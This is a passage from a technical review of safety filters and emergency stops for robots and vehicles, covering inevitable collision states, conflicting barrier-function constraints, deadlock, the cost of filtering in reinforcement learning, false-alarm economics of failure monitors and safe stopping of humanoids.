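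The designer can respond by using a replacement or a fallback instead of a veto, as control engineering filters do. The designer then has to supply a harmless action for every state in which the filter might intervene, but some states have no harmless action.

### States from which every action fails

A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it takes. Fraichard and Asama (2004) named these states in *Inevitable collision states*. When failure means collision, these are the states outside the largest safe set.

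The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* notes that this region is almost the same as the obstacle at low speeds but becomes much larger as speed rises. On a road too narrow for swerving, the car in the stopping-distance example can no longer stop in time once it is within 4.6 m of the obstacle at 5 m/s, 43.3 m at 20 m/s, or 90 m at 30 m/s.

A filter therefore has to keep the robot out of these states. In an article for *ERCIM News*, Fraichard reports that this is possible with an accurate forecast of how everything around the robot will move, and that he and his colleagues could then design motion strategies that guarantee no collision at all.

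Real robots have no such forecast. A cautious robot can instead treat each obstacle as if it might be anywhere it could reach, but Fraichard objects that these reachable regions grow over time until they cover everything. If pedestrians stand ten metres apart in a square grid and each can walk at 2 m/s in any direction, no point in the grid is more than 7.1 m from a pedestrian, so one of them could be at any given spot within 3.6 seconds. A robot that plans further ahead than that has no provably safe place to be, even if it stays put. Using probabilities instead can reduce the risk of a collision but cannot rule one out. *Motion Safety with People* also concludes that nobody can guarantee that a robot will never collide with people who share its workspace.

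### Guarantees that depend on other people

Fraichard's motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." One weaker guarantee is passive safety, which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) achieve it in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* by having the robot avoid a smaller set of states, those from which it would hit something before it could brake to a stop. This requires no forecast beyond the stopping time.

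For example, the delivery robot at full speed needs 1.5 seconds and 1.125 m to stop. In that time, a cyclist who comes round a corner at 5 m/s covers 7.5 m, so the robot has to see at least 8.6 m ahead. If a hedge limits its view to 4 m, it must slow to about 0.74 m/s.

Passive safety ensures only that the robot is stationary in any collision, so a cyclist may still ride into it. This is valuable to a pedestrian near a heavy robot, but much less so to the passengers of a car that has stopped in a motorway lane with a lorry approaching. An aeroplane in flight cannot offer passive safety because it cannot stop.

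Fraichard observes that if everything that moves were passively safe, there would be no collisions. Each party would have to be at rest at the moment of impact, and two things at rest cannot collide.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies a similar idea to road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their example is a car surrounded by others on a motorway. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle cannot escape, so no controller can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. They instead guarantee that a car following their rules will never cause a collision, and that no collisions will happen if everyone follows the rules.

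The rules turn ideas such as "keep a safe distance" into formulas. For one car following another, the minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time and then brakes at no less than b_min, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max.

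If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the required gap is 22 m. If the front car then hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs 47 m to stop, so it crashes at up to 17 m/s even though it kept the required gap. The guarantee does not cover this case because the front car slowed at more than 8 m/s².

A designer could cover this case by requiring a gap of 47 m at all times, but that would more than double the gap, and on a busy motorway other drivers would move into the space. A filter on one car cannot make other drivers obey the rules, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

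### Constraints that conflict

Most filters enforce several constraints at once, and proving that a filter can enforce each one separately does not prove that it can enforce them all together. The union of two safe sets is always a safe set, but their overlap might not be, because the action that keeps the system in one set may take it out of the other.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s between two walls, with brakes that work instantly and can deliver 6 m/s². An obstacle is 40 m ahead, and a lorry is following 10 m behind at the same speed. The lorry's driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so the lorry needs 60 m to stop. To avoid the obstacle, the car must brake at 5 m/s² or more. To avoid being hit from behind, it must take at least 50 m to stop, which means braking at 4 m/s² or less. The car could satisfy either constraint alone, but it has no admissible action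 because it cannot satisfy both.

The solution is to compute one safe set for both constraints and act sooner. The filter needed to act half a second earlier, when the obstacle was 50 m away and braking at 4 m/s² would just have satisfied both constraints. If the obstacle is a crate that has just fallen onto the road 40 m ahead, the filter could not have acted earlier.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that the constraints never conflict in a class of systems with an upper and a lower limit on each of several outputs, but the proof assumes that actions can be any size. For robots with limited actuators, *OcclusionCBF* (2026) builds the barrier function from an evasive manoeuvre, as Ames and colleagues do, and extends the method to moving obstacles that may be hidden from view. The method guarantees that an action is available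 and prevents collisions, but only if the obstacles move in ways that the prediction covers.

In some systems, a filter's constraints can conflict, but only rarely. For a four-rotor drone, *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that two of the constraints can conflict only when the obstacle is above the drone, exactly along its line of thrust. The drone can leave such a position immediately, but while it is there the filter must relax one of them.

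If constraints conflict, the filter needs a way to choose between them. *Feasibility Evaluation of Quadratic Programs for Constrained Control* (2025) offers a fast test for whether any admissible action exists. If none exists and the system is allowed to relax the constraints, the same method helps select a subset the system can satisfy. In the lorry example, that means choosing between hitting the obstacle and being hit from behind. The designer has to set the priority beforehand, because the safety proof does not determine it.

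Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, study groups of robots that must avoid one another. Their filter is allowed to violate its constraint by some amount, called slack, so that it always has an action to choose. They prove an upper limit on the slack and enlarge the safety margin to compensate. Penalising slack more heavily reduces it, but some always remains because the robots have limited braking power.

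### Safe but stuck

"The robot eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. A stationary robot can satisfy every safety constraint forever without getting there. Hsu and colleagues recall that this was common in early robots that moved among people, and it became known as the "freezing robot" problem. Some prototype driverless cars that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy motorway took the exit instead.

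A barrier-function filter can leave a robot stuck even when a clear path to the goal exists. For example, suppose a controller always steers a robot straight towards its goal, at a speed proportional to the distance. A round pillar with a radius of 1 m stands in the way, with its centre 3 m east of the goal, and the robot approaches from due east. At the pillar's edge, 4 m east of the goal, the controller still commands the robot to move west. The filter selects the permitted velocity closest to that command. Any westward motion would take the robot into the pillar, and a sideways velocity is no closer to the command than zero velocity, so the filter selects zero and the robot stops there permanently.

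Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, work out where such stuck points occur. For a robot that can set its velocity directly, a point x* away from the goal is a stuck point exactly when

h(x*) = 0 and u_task(x*) = δ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0.

Under the first condition, the robot is on the edge of the safe set. In the second, ∇h points directly away from the obstacle, the direction in which the barrier function h rises fastest. The controller's command u_task points directly toward the obstacle, so the filter cancels all of it.

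In the pillar example, a robot that arrives 1 cm off the line slides around the pillar and reaches the goal. Other stuck points attract the robot from a region of starting positions. Mestres and colleagues prove that for systems with two state variables and a bounded unsafe set, such as a single pillar, the number of stuck points is odd, so there is always at least one. They also give an example with an irregularly shaped obstacle where some stuck points attract the system no matter which stabilising controller the designer chooses.

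The usual remedies do not remove these stuck points. Replacing the command instead of vetoing it does not help, because the filter already does this and the replacement is to stand still. Triggering the filter earlier does not help either. Mestres and colleagues show that the stuck points stay the same whatever barrier function describes the safe set and however early it starts to slow the robot. A larger safe set may only move the edge on which they lie. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a larger set can make a filter less conservative, but how often the filter intervenes also depends on its design.

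Adding progress towards the goal as a second hard constraint can again leave no action that satisfies both constraints, for example because of limits on the actuators. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) takes this approach, and its guarantee relies on the assumption that such an action always exists.

Changing the main controller works better. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trained a controller together with its filter on a task with one circular obstacle. Before training, the robot got stuck at one point from a range of starting positions. After training, it reached the goal in every test run. The paths suggested that a stuck point remained but no longer attracted the robot, which is the best possible result for the linear controllers in that experiment.

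*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), which tested a filter on four-legged and humanoid robots, describes deadlock as a limitation of all filters that do not plan ahead. According to the paper, the usual solution is a navigation layer that guides the main controller away from places where the robot would get stuck. In the pillar example, a planner could choose to pass on the left and first send the robot to a point beside the pillar.

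Groups of robots can also block one another. If two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, each filter correctly stops its own robot, and neither moves again. *FORMULA* (2026) reports that teams moving in formation stall in narrow passages, sometimes even when the original command was physically possible. When a robot is nearly stationary and its safety constraints dominate, the paper's method shifts the formation's target positions until the conflict eases. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) handles robots of different types if each has a backup manoeuvre that stops it within a known time, but it does not guarantee that they keep making progress.

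Rostomyan and colleagues do prove that their robots avoid deadlock. Their filter includes a table of how much each robot yields to each of the others, so two robots that meet can respond differently. The proof holds when both this table and the main controller meet certain conditions, whereas the invariance argument places no conditions on the main controller.

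## What a safety layer costs in performance

Experiments with real safety filters find losses in performance, some of them large, but a filter does not always make a system worse at its job. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions it doesn't. Many engineers assume that it does, as do several earlier papers cited there, because a filter removes options and can interrupt a manoeuvre halfway through. If the controller learns by trial and error, the filter might also block attempts it would have learned from.

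### The optimality theorem

In reinforcement learning, a controller in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′, which may be partly random. Training looks for a policy with the highest return, which is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

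The safety-critical version of the problem adds the requirement that the probability of ever entering the failure set be exactly zero. An action is therefore safe only if every possible next state lies in the largest safe set, Ω*. A(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. The perfect filter that Hsu and colleagues defined can be written as a function φ, where φ(s, a) is always in A(s), and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is in A(s).

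The filtered decision process is the learner's environment with this filter built in. When the learner proposes a, the environment responds to φ(s, a). The learner needs no information about the filter. The theorem has three parts:

1. **Safe learning.** Whatever the learner proposes during training, the system never leaves Ω*.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
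3. **Optimality.** If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

The first part is the invariance argument again. The second holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process, with fixed rules and bounded rewards. For the third, compare the equations for the best achievable return V. In the filtered process,

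V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). In the safety-critical problem,

V(s) = max over a in A(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

As the action a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set and are identical. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal.

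Suppose the delivery robot is on a stretch of pavement where only speeds up to 0.7 m/s are safe. Its reward equals its speed, and it can select 1.5 m/s, 0.7 m/s or a stop. The filter replaces 1.5 m/s with a stop. A robot that trains behind this filter learns to select 0.7 m/s, the best safe action, because selecting 1.5 m/s earns nothing. The crude replacement therefore does no lasting harm to its performance. The theorem covers this robot but not a controller that learned on open pavement, which keeps selecting 1.5 m/s and stays stopped.

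### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. Both use a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing a wall. The car's sensors produce 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second. That is far too many to calculate Ω* exactly, so the team trained neural networks to approximate the fallback and the safety value function.

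They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter uses the network's estimate of whether the current state is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and passes the action only if the car comes almost to rest without a violation.

One baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, run without a filter but with each training episode ended at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep expected violations within a set limit. The team ran each method five times and compared them after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

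With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations during training. With the value-based filter, it committed some, but fewer than with either baseline. On Goal, both filtered policies matched the return of unfiltered SAC, while CPO needed much longer training to do so. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with the highest return, above the level CPO eventually reached.

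A filter cannot add new safe policies, so the higher return on Circle must come from easier learning. Fast driving near a wall often causes violations, and the filter keeps them from taking up training time. On Goal, the shortest route often misses the obstacles, so there is less to gain from a filter.

The tasks also suit filters well, because stopping is always harmless for this car. The rollout check relies on this, so a car in a motorway lane could not use it.

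### Where performance is lost

Real filters usually protect a safe set Ω that is smaller than Ω*. The total loss then has three components:

V_free − V_actual = (V_free − V_safe) + (V_safe − V_Ω) + (V_Ω − V_actual).

V_free is the best return with no safety requirement, V_safe is the best return of any safe policy, V_Ω is the best return for a system that has to stay in Ω, and V_actual is the return the controller achieves with its filter running.

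With a perfect filter, V_safe − V_Ω is zero, and the theorem shows that V_Ω − V_actual shrinks to zero as learning proceeds. The same proof works for any smaller safe set, provided the filter allows every action that keeps the system inside that set. The theorem does not bound V_free − V_safe, the performance lost by forbidding all risk. This loss can be large, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure makes an action unsafe.

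*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of shrinking the safe set. Its method, AutoSafe, blends the learner's action with that of a safe controller designed in advance. The safe controller has almost no influence deep inside the safe set and takes over completely at the edge. Raising a threshold, Δ, moves that edge inwards. At Δ = 0 the set is as large as the safe controller can protect, and at Δ = 1 the safe controller is always in charge. The table gives averages over five training runs.

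| Δ | Return, four-legged robot | Violations, four-legged robot | Return, drone | Violations, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,485 | 1.0 | 498 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 2,550 | 0.6 | 564 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2,015 | 0 | 741 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1,479 | 0 | 694 | 0 |
| 1 | 1,417 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The four-legged robot lost more than half its return between Δ = 0 and Δ = 0.75, although the runs varied widely. The drone did best with a medium-sized safe set. At Δ = 0.75 the safe set is half as wide in every direction as at Δ = 0, so with the drone's 12 state variables it has only 1/4,096 of the original volume, yet the drone's return was just 6% below its best. The loss in return depends on whether the task needs the excluded states, not on how many there are.

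### Controllers that keep triggering their filters

The difference V_Ω − V_actual can be large when a controller was trained without its safety filter. The controller repeatedly outputs actions that the filter has to correct, and this causes jerky motion that engineers call "chattering".

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this loss with a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds while staying within limits 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have exceeded those limits. The maximum score was 250.

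A controller trained without a filter scored 222 when it flew without one and 200 when the team added one. A controller trained behind the filter, with a penalty for each correction, scored 214 with the filter on. Training behind the filter therefore recovered 14 of the 22 points lost by adding it, leaving about 8 points lost to respecting the limits. This split is rough because scores varied by around 15 points across runs and starting positions, but it suggests that most of the loss came from the mismatch between controller and filter. Training behind the filter also more than halved the chattering.

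In tests on a real drone, the controller trained without a filter scored 264 out of a possible 375, and the one trained with the filter scored 316. A third controller, trained without a filter but penalised for breaking the limits, scored 312. On this simpler task, the penalty improved the score nearly as much as training with the filter did.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the optimality theorem to games between two robots. The extended theorem shows that if both robots train behind perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, then neither could gain by switching to any other safe strategy either.

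They tested the idea on a touchdown game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the opponent's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, policies trained with a learned filter won 76.5% of their games. Adding the same filter to policies trained without it raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points, but changed win rates by no more than about 7 points.

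In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut one type of policy's win rate from 68% to 46%, while the policy's share of violation-free games stayed at about 70%. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results of such policies to frequent overrides. Even their own method committed violations in 10% of the symmetric games, because its filter is only an approximation. They leave open how far the theorem extends to imperfect filters. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains a filter, notes that its guarantee does not cover the controller it deploys.

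Training behind a filter does not always solve the problem. Cao and colleagues trained a cart to balance a pole at a target position while the safe controller pulled the cart back towards the centre. Their comparison filter handed all control to the safe controller at the edge of the safe set. With the target 10 or 20 cm from the centre, overrides became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, and learning stalled. During an override, many different proposals lead to the same action, so the outcome does not show which proposal would have been better. AutoSafe, which blends the learner's proposal with the safe controller's action, kept improving because the proposal usually still has some effect.

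This result is compatible with the convergence part of the theorem, which only carries over guarantees that an algorithm already has. Learning with large neural networks usually has no such guarantees. The comparison filter was also far from perfect, since it used only the state to decide when to take over and so could override a safe action.

### Removing the filter after training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched off the safety filter after training to see whether policies had learned to behave safely without it. Every policy they tested broke the limits. The effect of removing the filter on the drone's score depended on how heavily training had penalised the filter's corrections.

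| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a light penalty, the policy came to depend on the filter to fly the drone at all. Heavier penalties removed that dependence and reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The heaviest penalty lowered performance by about 12 points.

The optimality theorem allows this dependence because it covers the policy and the filter as a pair. In the delivery robot example, whenever stopping is best, a learner could just as well command 1.5 m/s as a stop, since the filter turns both into the same action. Training behind a filter is therefore not enough for prevention-based safety. If the filter later fails, the controller may be more dangerous than one that never had a filter. Penalising corrections during training discourages unsafe proposals.

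### The freezing robot problem

Sometimes even the best safe policy is useless. The best-known case is the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause described in 2010. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes their definition: once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

A robot 0.5 m wide that has to keep 0.5 m between itself and the centre of each person needs a gap of 1.5 m between people's centres. If people stand in a square grid with 0.2 people per square metre, they are 2.2 m apart and the robot can pass. At 0.55 people per square metre, they are 1.35 m apart and it cannot. If the robot also allows for each person moving 0.4 m in an unexpected direction, it needs 2.3 m and freezes even at the lower density.

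Better prediction would remove the extra 0.4 m, but it would not help in the denser crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. People in a crowd make room for one another, so a gap may open once the robot starts to move, but a planner that treats everyone's path as fixed will not anticipate that gap.

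One remedy is to predict the robot's and the pedestrians' paths together, assuming that they will cooperate. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) notes that this should work for people who are already moving, but that other situations call for more complex social behaviour, such as asking to pass. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can address pedestrians to clear a path. *Frozone* (2020) is closer to prevention, because it predicts where pedestrians are about to leave too little room, so that the robot can avoid the area before it gets stuck.

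Later work also broadened the definition of freezing. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* argues that performance suffers well before a robot stops completely. It cites one study in which performance became three times worse as crowd density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until density reached 0.55. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes freezing as an ongoing challenge and explores giving the user more control.

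This is consistent with the optimality theorem. If the failure set includes coming within half a metre of anyone, and the model allows pedestrians to walk in any direction, the best safe policy may be to stand still. A perfect filter lets the robot reach that optimum, but the robot still delivers nothing. The loss is in V_free − V_safe. Assuming that people cooperate reduces this loss by ruling out some of their possible movements, but the robot's safety then depends on people making room.

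### Alarms that cost more than they save

Unlike a perfect filter, a real monitor raises false alarms, and responding to each one takes time. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated when an alarm is worth acting on. They studied two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their data consist of 1,562 simulated episodes, 262 of which failed. The team saved the state of the robot and its controller at regular points and restarted from these saved states with different responses, which produced 128,340 simulated branches.

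The response in the main calculation is to stop, reset the scene and try again. One reset costs 1 unit, and each time step costs c. The other quantities are:

- p, the share of attempts that fail
- d, the share of failures that the monitor detects
- T_f, the length of a failed attempt, and t_d, the average time of the alarm in a detected failure
- f, the share of successful attempts that the monitor interrupts
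- t_fa, the average time of a false alarm, and T_s, the average time at which those attempts would have succeeded
- C, the expected cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes

A failed attempt needs a reset whether or not the monitor detects it. Detection therefore saves only the remaining time, c(T_f − t_d). A false alarm throws away an attempt that was going to succeed. It adds a reset and a new attempt, at a cost of 1 + C, and saves the time the original attempt still needed, c(T_s − t_fa). At the break-even point, average savings equal average losses:

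p d c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) f [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)].

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)].

The new attempt costs C here because, at break-even, intervening and never intervening cost the same.

The team set c so that a typical successful attempt takes a tenth as long as a reset, which gives c = 0.1/97 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.1/112 for π0.5. The table shows results for a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has moved 1 cm or less between checks for a while.

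| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail, p | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures detected, d | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Length of a failed attempt, T_f | 220 steps | 220 steps |
| Alarm time in failures, t_d | 133.0 steps | 129.3 steps |
| False-alarm time, t_fa | 61.9 steps | 62.7 steps |
| Natural length of interrupted successes, T_s | 116.0 steps | 128.9 steps |
| Cost without intervention, C | 0.297 | 0.255 |
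| Break-even false-alarm rate, f* | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, p/(1 − p) is 0.159. A detected failure saves 0.0897 units, or 0.0788 after multiplying by d, and a false alarm loses 1.241. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore f* = 0.159 × 0.0788 / 1.241 = 1.01%. The monitor raised false alarms at about seven times that rate, and acting on them added 0.084 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%.

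An ideal detector would catch every failure at the first step (d = 1 and t_d = 0), but each detected failure would still save only 220 steps, or 0.227 of a reset. A false alarm just before the robot would have finished loses 1.297 resets, 5.7 times what a detected failure saves. Successful attempts also outnumber failed ones by 6.3 to 1. The detector therefore yields a net saving only if it interrupts fewer than one successful attempt in 36, or 2.8%. Depending on when the false alarms occur, this limit is 2.8–3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% for π0.5.

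These figures measure task time, not injury. Every failure in the data was a robot running out of time, and the simulation did not count damage. If the formula is extended to include damage equivalent to ten resets per failure, and the ideal detector prevents all of it, the tolerable false-alarm rate for OpenVLA-OFT rises from 2.8% to about 56%. The 2.8% limit is a reason not to reset a robot arm whenever it seems slow, but it is not a reason to leave out an emergency brake.

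The usual ways of assessing monitors did not reveal the problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared five measures of detection and timing across 15 combinations of monitor and test data. Of the 75 verdicts, 61 favoured the monitors, but acting on the alarms did not reliably save time over never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. A rule that stopped every attempt at step 168 did better than the movement monitor, with almost no extra overhead. Monitors did save time in some tests with deliberately weakened controllers. In the best case, 34% of attempts failed, which more than triples the odds of failure.

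The response to an alarm also affects performance. The team also tried a scripted recovery in which the arm pauses, puts down anything it is holding, backs away and then continues. Replacing resets with this script reduced the extra performance loss from alarms by a factor of between 3 and 13, but this was still not enough to show a clear benefit with the two main controllers. A similar trade-off arises when a fallible language model judges another agent's actions, or when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

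### What overrides cost a human driver

A filter can also supervise a person, who cannot retrain for millions of steps. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters on 83 people driving a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Both filters used the same learned safety value function. The last-resort filter did nothing until the car reached the edge of the safe set, then took over completely. The human-centred filter chose the action closest to the driver's own that kept the safety value from falling by more than 30% in each control step.

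The team assigned 29 people to each filter and 25 to a group with no help. Participants drove unassisted for five minutes, under their group's condition for ten, and unassisted again for five. To allow for a placebo effect, the researchers told everyone they might receive AI assistance in the middle session. They recorded crashes, departures from the track, lap times, jerkiness and the size of each correction, and asked drivers how safe, smooth and satisfying the session felt and how much control they had.

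The human-centred filter intervened during 30% of the driving time and the last-resort filter during 20%, but the human-centred filter's average correction was about 40% smaller. Drivers who used it reported more control and a smoother ride than those with the last-resort filter, and they were more satisfied than either of the other groups. It greatly reduced failures compared with unassisted driving, mainly by keeping cars on the track. The difference in collisions was not statistically significant.

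Judging the filters by how often they intervened would therefore have favoured the one that drivers liked less. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, although their lead over the human-centred group was not significant. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest reduction in drivers' sense of control.

The study found no significant loss of speed. During the assisted session, only the human-centred group averaged under three minutes on its final lap. In the last session, with the filters off, average lap times rose in both filter groups, while the unassisted group kept improving. These differences were not significant either, but Oh and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have relied on the filter instead of learning when to brake.

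## Robot experiments on stopping, recovering and retraining

A stop protects people only if the machine can reach a harmless state from wherever it is when the stop begins. Robot experiments have started to measure how often that is possible and have compared stopping with other responses, such as backing away or correcting the controller.

### What an emergency stop does

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

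- In category 0, the control system cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to rest.
- In category 1, the motors stay powered while they bring the machine to rest, and then the system cuts the power.
- In category 2, the motors bring the machine to rest and stay powered afterwards.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Both suit many factory arms, because the base is bolted to the floor and brakes lock the joints when the power is off. The stopped arm needs no energy or software to stay in place.

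A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If someone cuts the power while it is walking, it falls, and it may land on the person the stop was meant to protect. A humanoid therefore needs a fallback controller that brings it to a balanced stand and holds it there.

### The states from which a humanoid can stop

The fallback controller will not succeed from every position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, studied where it works, in a project by Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens. Their fallback brings the robot to a standing pose with both feet on the ground and both arms in a default position. For a state x, they define

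V_stop(x) is the probability that the robot, if it begins to stop in state x, reaches the standing pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint.

This is a reach-avoid probability, because the robot has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. The safe-stoppable envelope is the set of states where V_stop(x) is at least α, the confidence the designer requires. The envelope depends on the fallback. A better fallback might still succeed from a state outside the envelope, so such a state is not necessarily an inevitable collision state.

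Exact reachability methods cannot handle a robot with 29 joints, so the team trained a neural network to estimate V_stop:

1. They recorded the robot's state at many moments during its normal task.
2. They loaded each state into a simulator and started the fallback from there.
3. They labelled the state 1 if the robot reached the standing pose without incident, and 0 otherwise.
4. They trained the network to predict the label from the state.

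Each simulated stop gives only a label of 0 or 1, but the training penalty, cross-entropy, is lowest when the network outputs the average label for each kind of state, which is V_stop.

Most moments in a task are easy to classify, so the network learns little from them. After each round of training, the team therefore sampled more densely in the parts of the task where the network's errors were largest. In simulation, a monitor trained this way on 7,339 labelled states recognised 87.9% of unstoppable states and 94.3% of stoppable ones. A monitor trained on 7,212 evenly spaced states recognised only 78.3% of unstoppable states, and reaching 89.2% took 12,564 evenly spaced states.

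The designer can make the monitor more cautious by changing its threshold. At the most cautious setting in a separate simulated test, it flagged 99.4% of unstoppable states but also 38% of stoppable ones.

The team then tested the method on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, which picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. An augmented-reality headset projected virtual surroundings onto the real robot, so the team could record realistic movements without real collisions. On five runs not used in training, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unstoppable states and 70.0% of stoppable ones, so it would have raised a false alarm in 30% of stoppable states. The researchers tested the stops by replaying the recorded states in the simulator, not on the physical robot, so these rates measure agreement with the simulation. They leave connecting the monitor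 to the stop itself for future work.

The most worrying result was the fallback's failure rate. When the team sampled states evenly over time from 33 of the G1's runs, the simulated stop failed from 35.1% of those states, so pressing the button at a random moment would have led to a failed stop about one time in three. In a typical simulated failure, the robot's feet stayed still but its upper body hit something during the stop. The fallback had no information about the robot's surroundings, and the risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

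This limits what the monitor could achieve by triggering stops itself. If the monitor stopped the robot whenever it was about to leave the envelope, the robot might never pick up the object. A fallback that withdraws the arms along a clear path would solve more of the problem. Sun and colleagues suggest using the failures they found to improve the fallback, which would enlarge the envelope.

The estimates also depend on the floor. On a simulated floor with more grip, the share of unstoppable states rose from 30.5% to 36.8%, and the monitor recognized only 74.7% of them, down from 88.8%. The robot's feet slip slightly on a normal floor as it brakes, but with more grip they catch, and the robot can tip over them.

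Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unstoppable states meets the requirements of SIL 2, the second of four reliability grades for industrial safety functions. This is too optimistic, because the 99% comes from simulation and a safety grade has to cover the whole chain, including the sensors, computer and fallback. Three of the study's authors took a more cautious view five months later.

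### The fail-passive gap

That later work is *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a feasibility study from Siemens. Machinery safety standards assume that machines are fail-passive, meaning they become safe when they lose power, but a balancing humanoid does not. Ding and colleagues call the resulting certification problem the "fail-passive gap".

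To find the gap, they built a conventional safety system around a G1 working in a 3 by 1.5 metre area. A light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, guards the open side. If someone crosses it or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sends a wireless command and the robot stops in a balanced standing position.

They compared this with a published Siemens design for an ordinary emergency stop, in which two heavy-duty switches cut the power. In that design, the expected rate of dangerous failures per billion hours is 0.9 for detecting the emergency, 5.0 for deciding to stop and 1.5 for cutting the power. The total is about 7.4, or one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation. Engineers can calculate the first two rates for the humanoid's safety system in the same way, but nobody has a figure for the third, because the robot's own balancing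 software carries out the stop on a computer that is not safety-rated. The total is therefore unknown, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete system meets a safety grade.

They tentatively compare the robot's stop with category 1. But category 1 ends with a power cut, which would make a standing humanoid collapse. If the motors have to stay on, the stop fits the definition of category 2, which does not count as an emergency stop.

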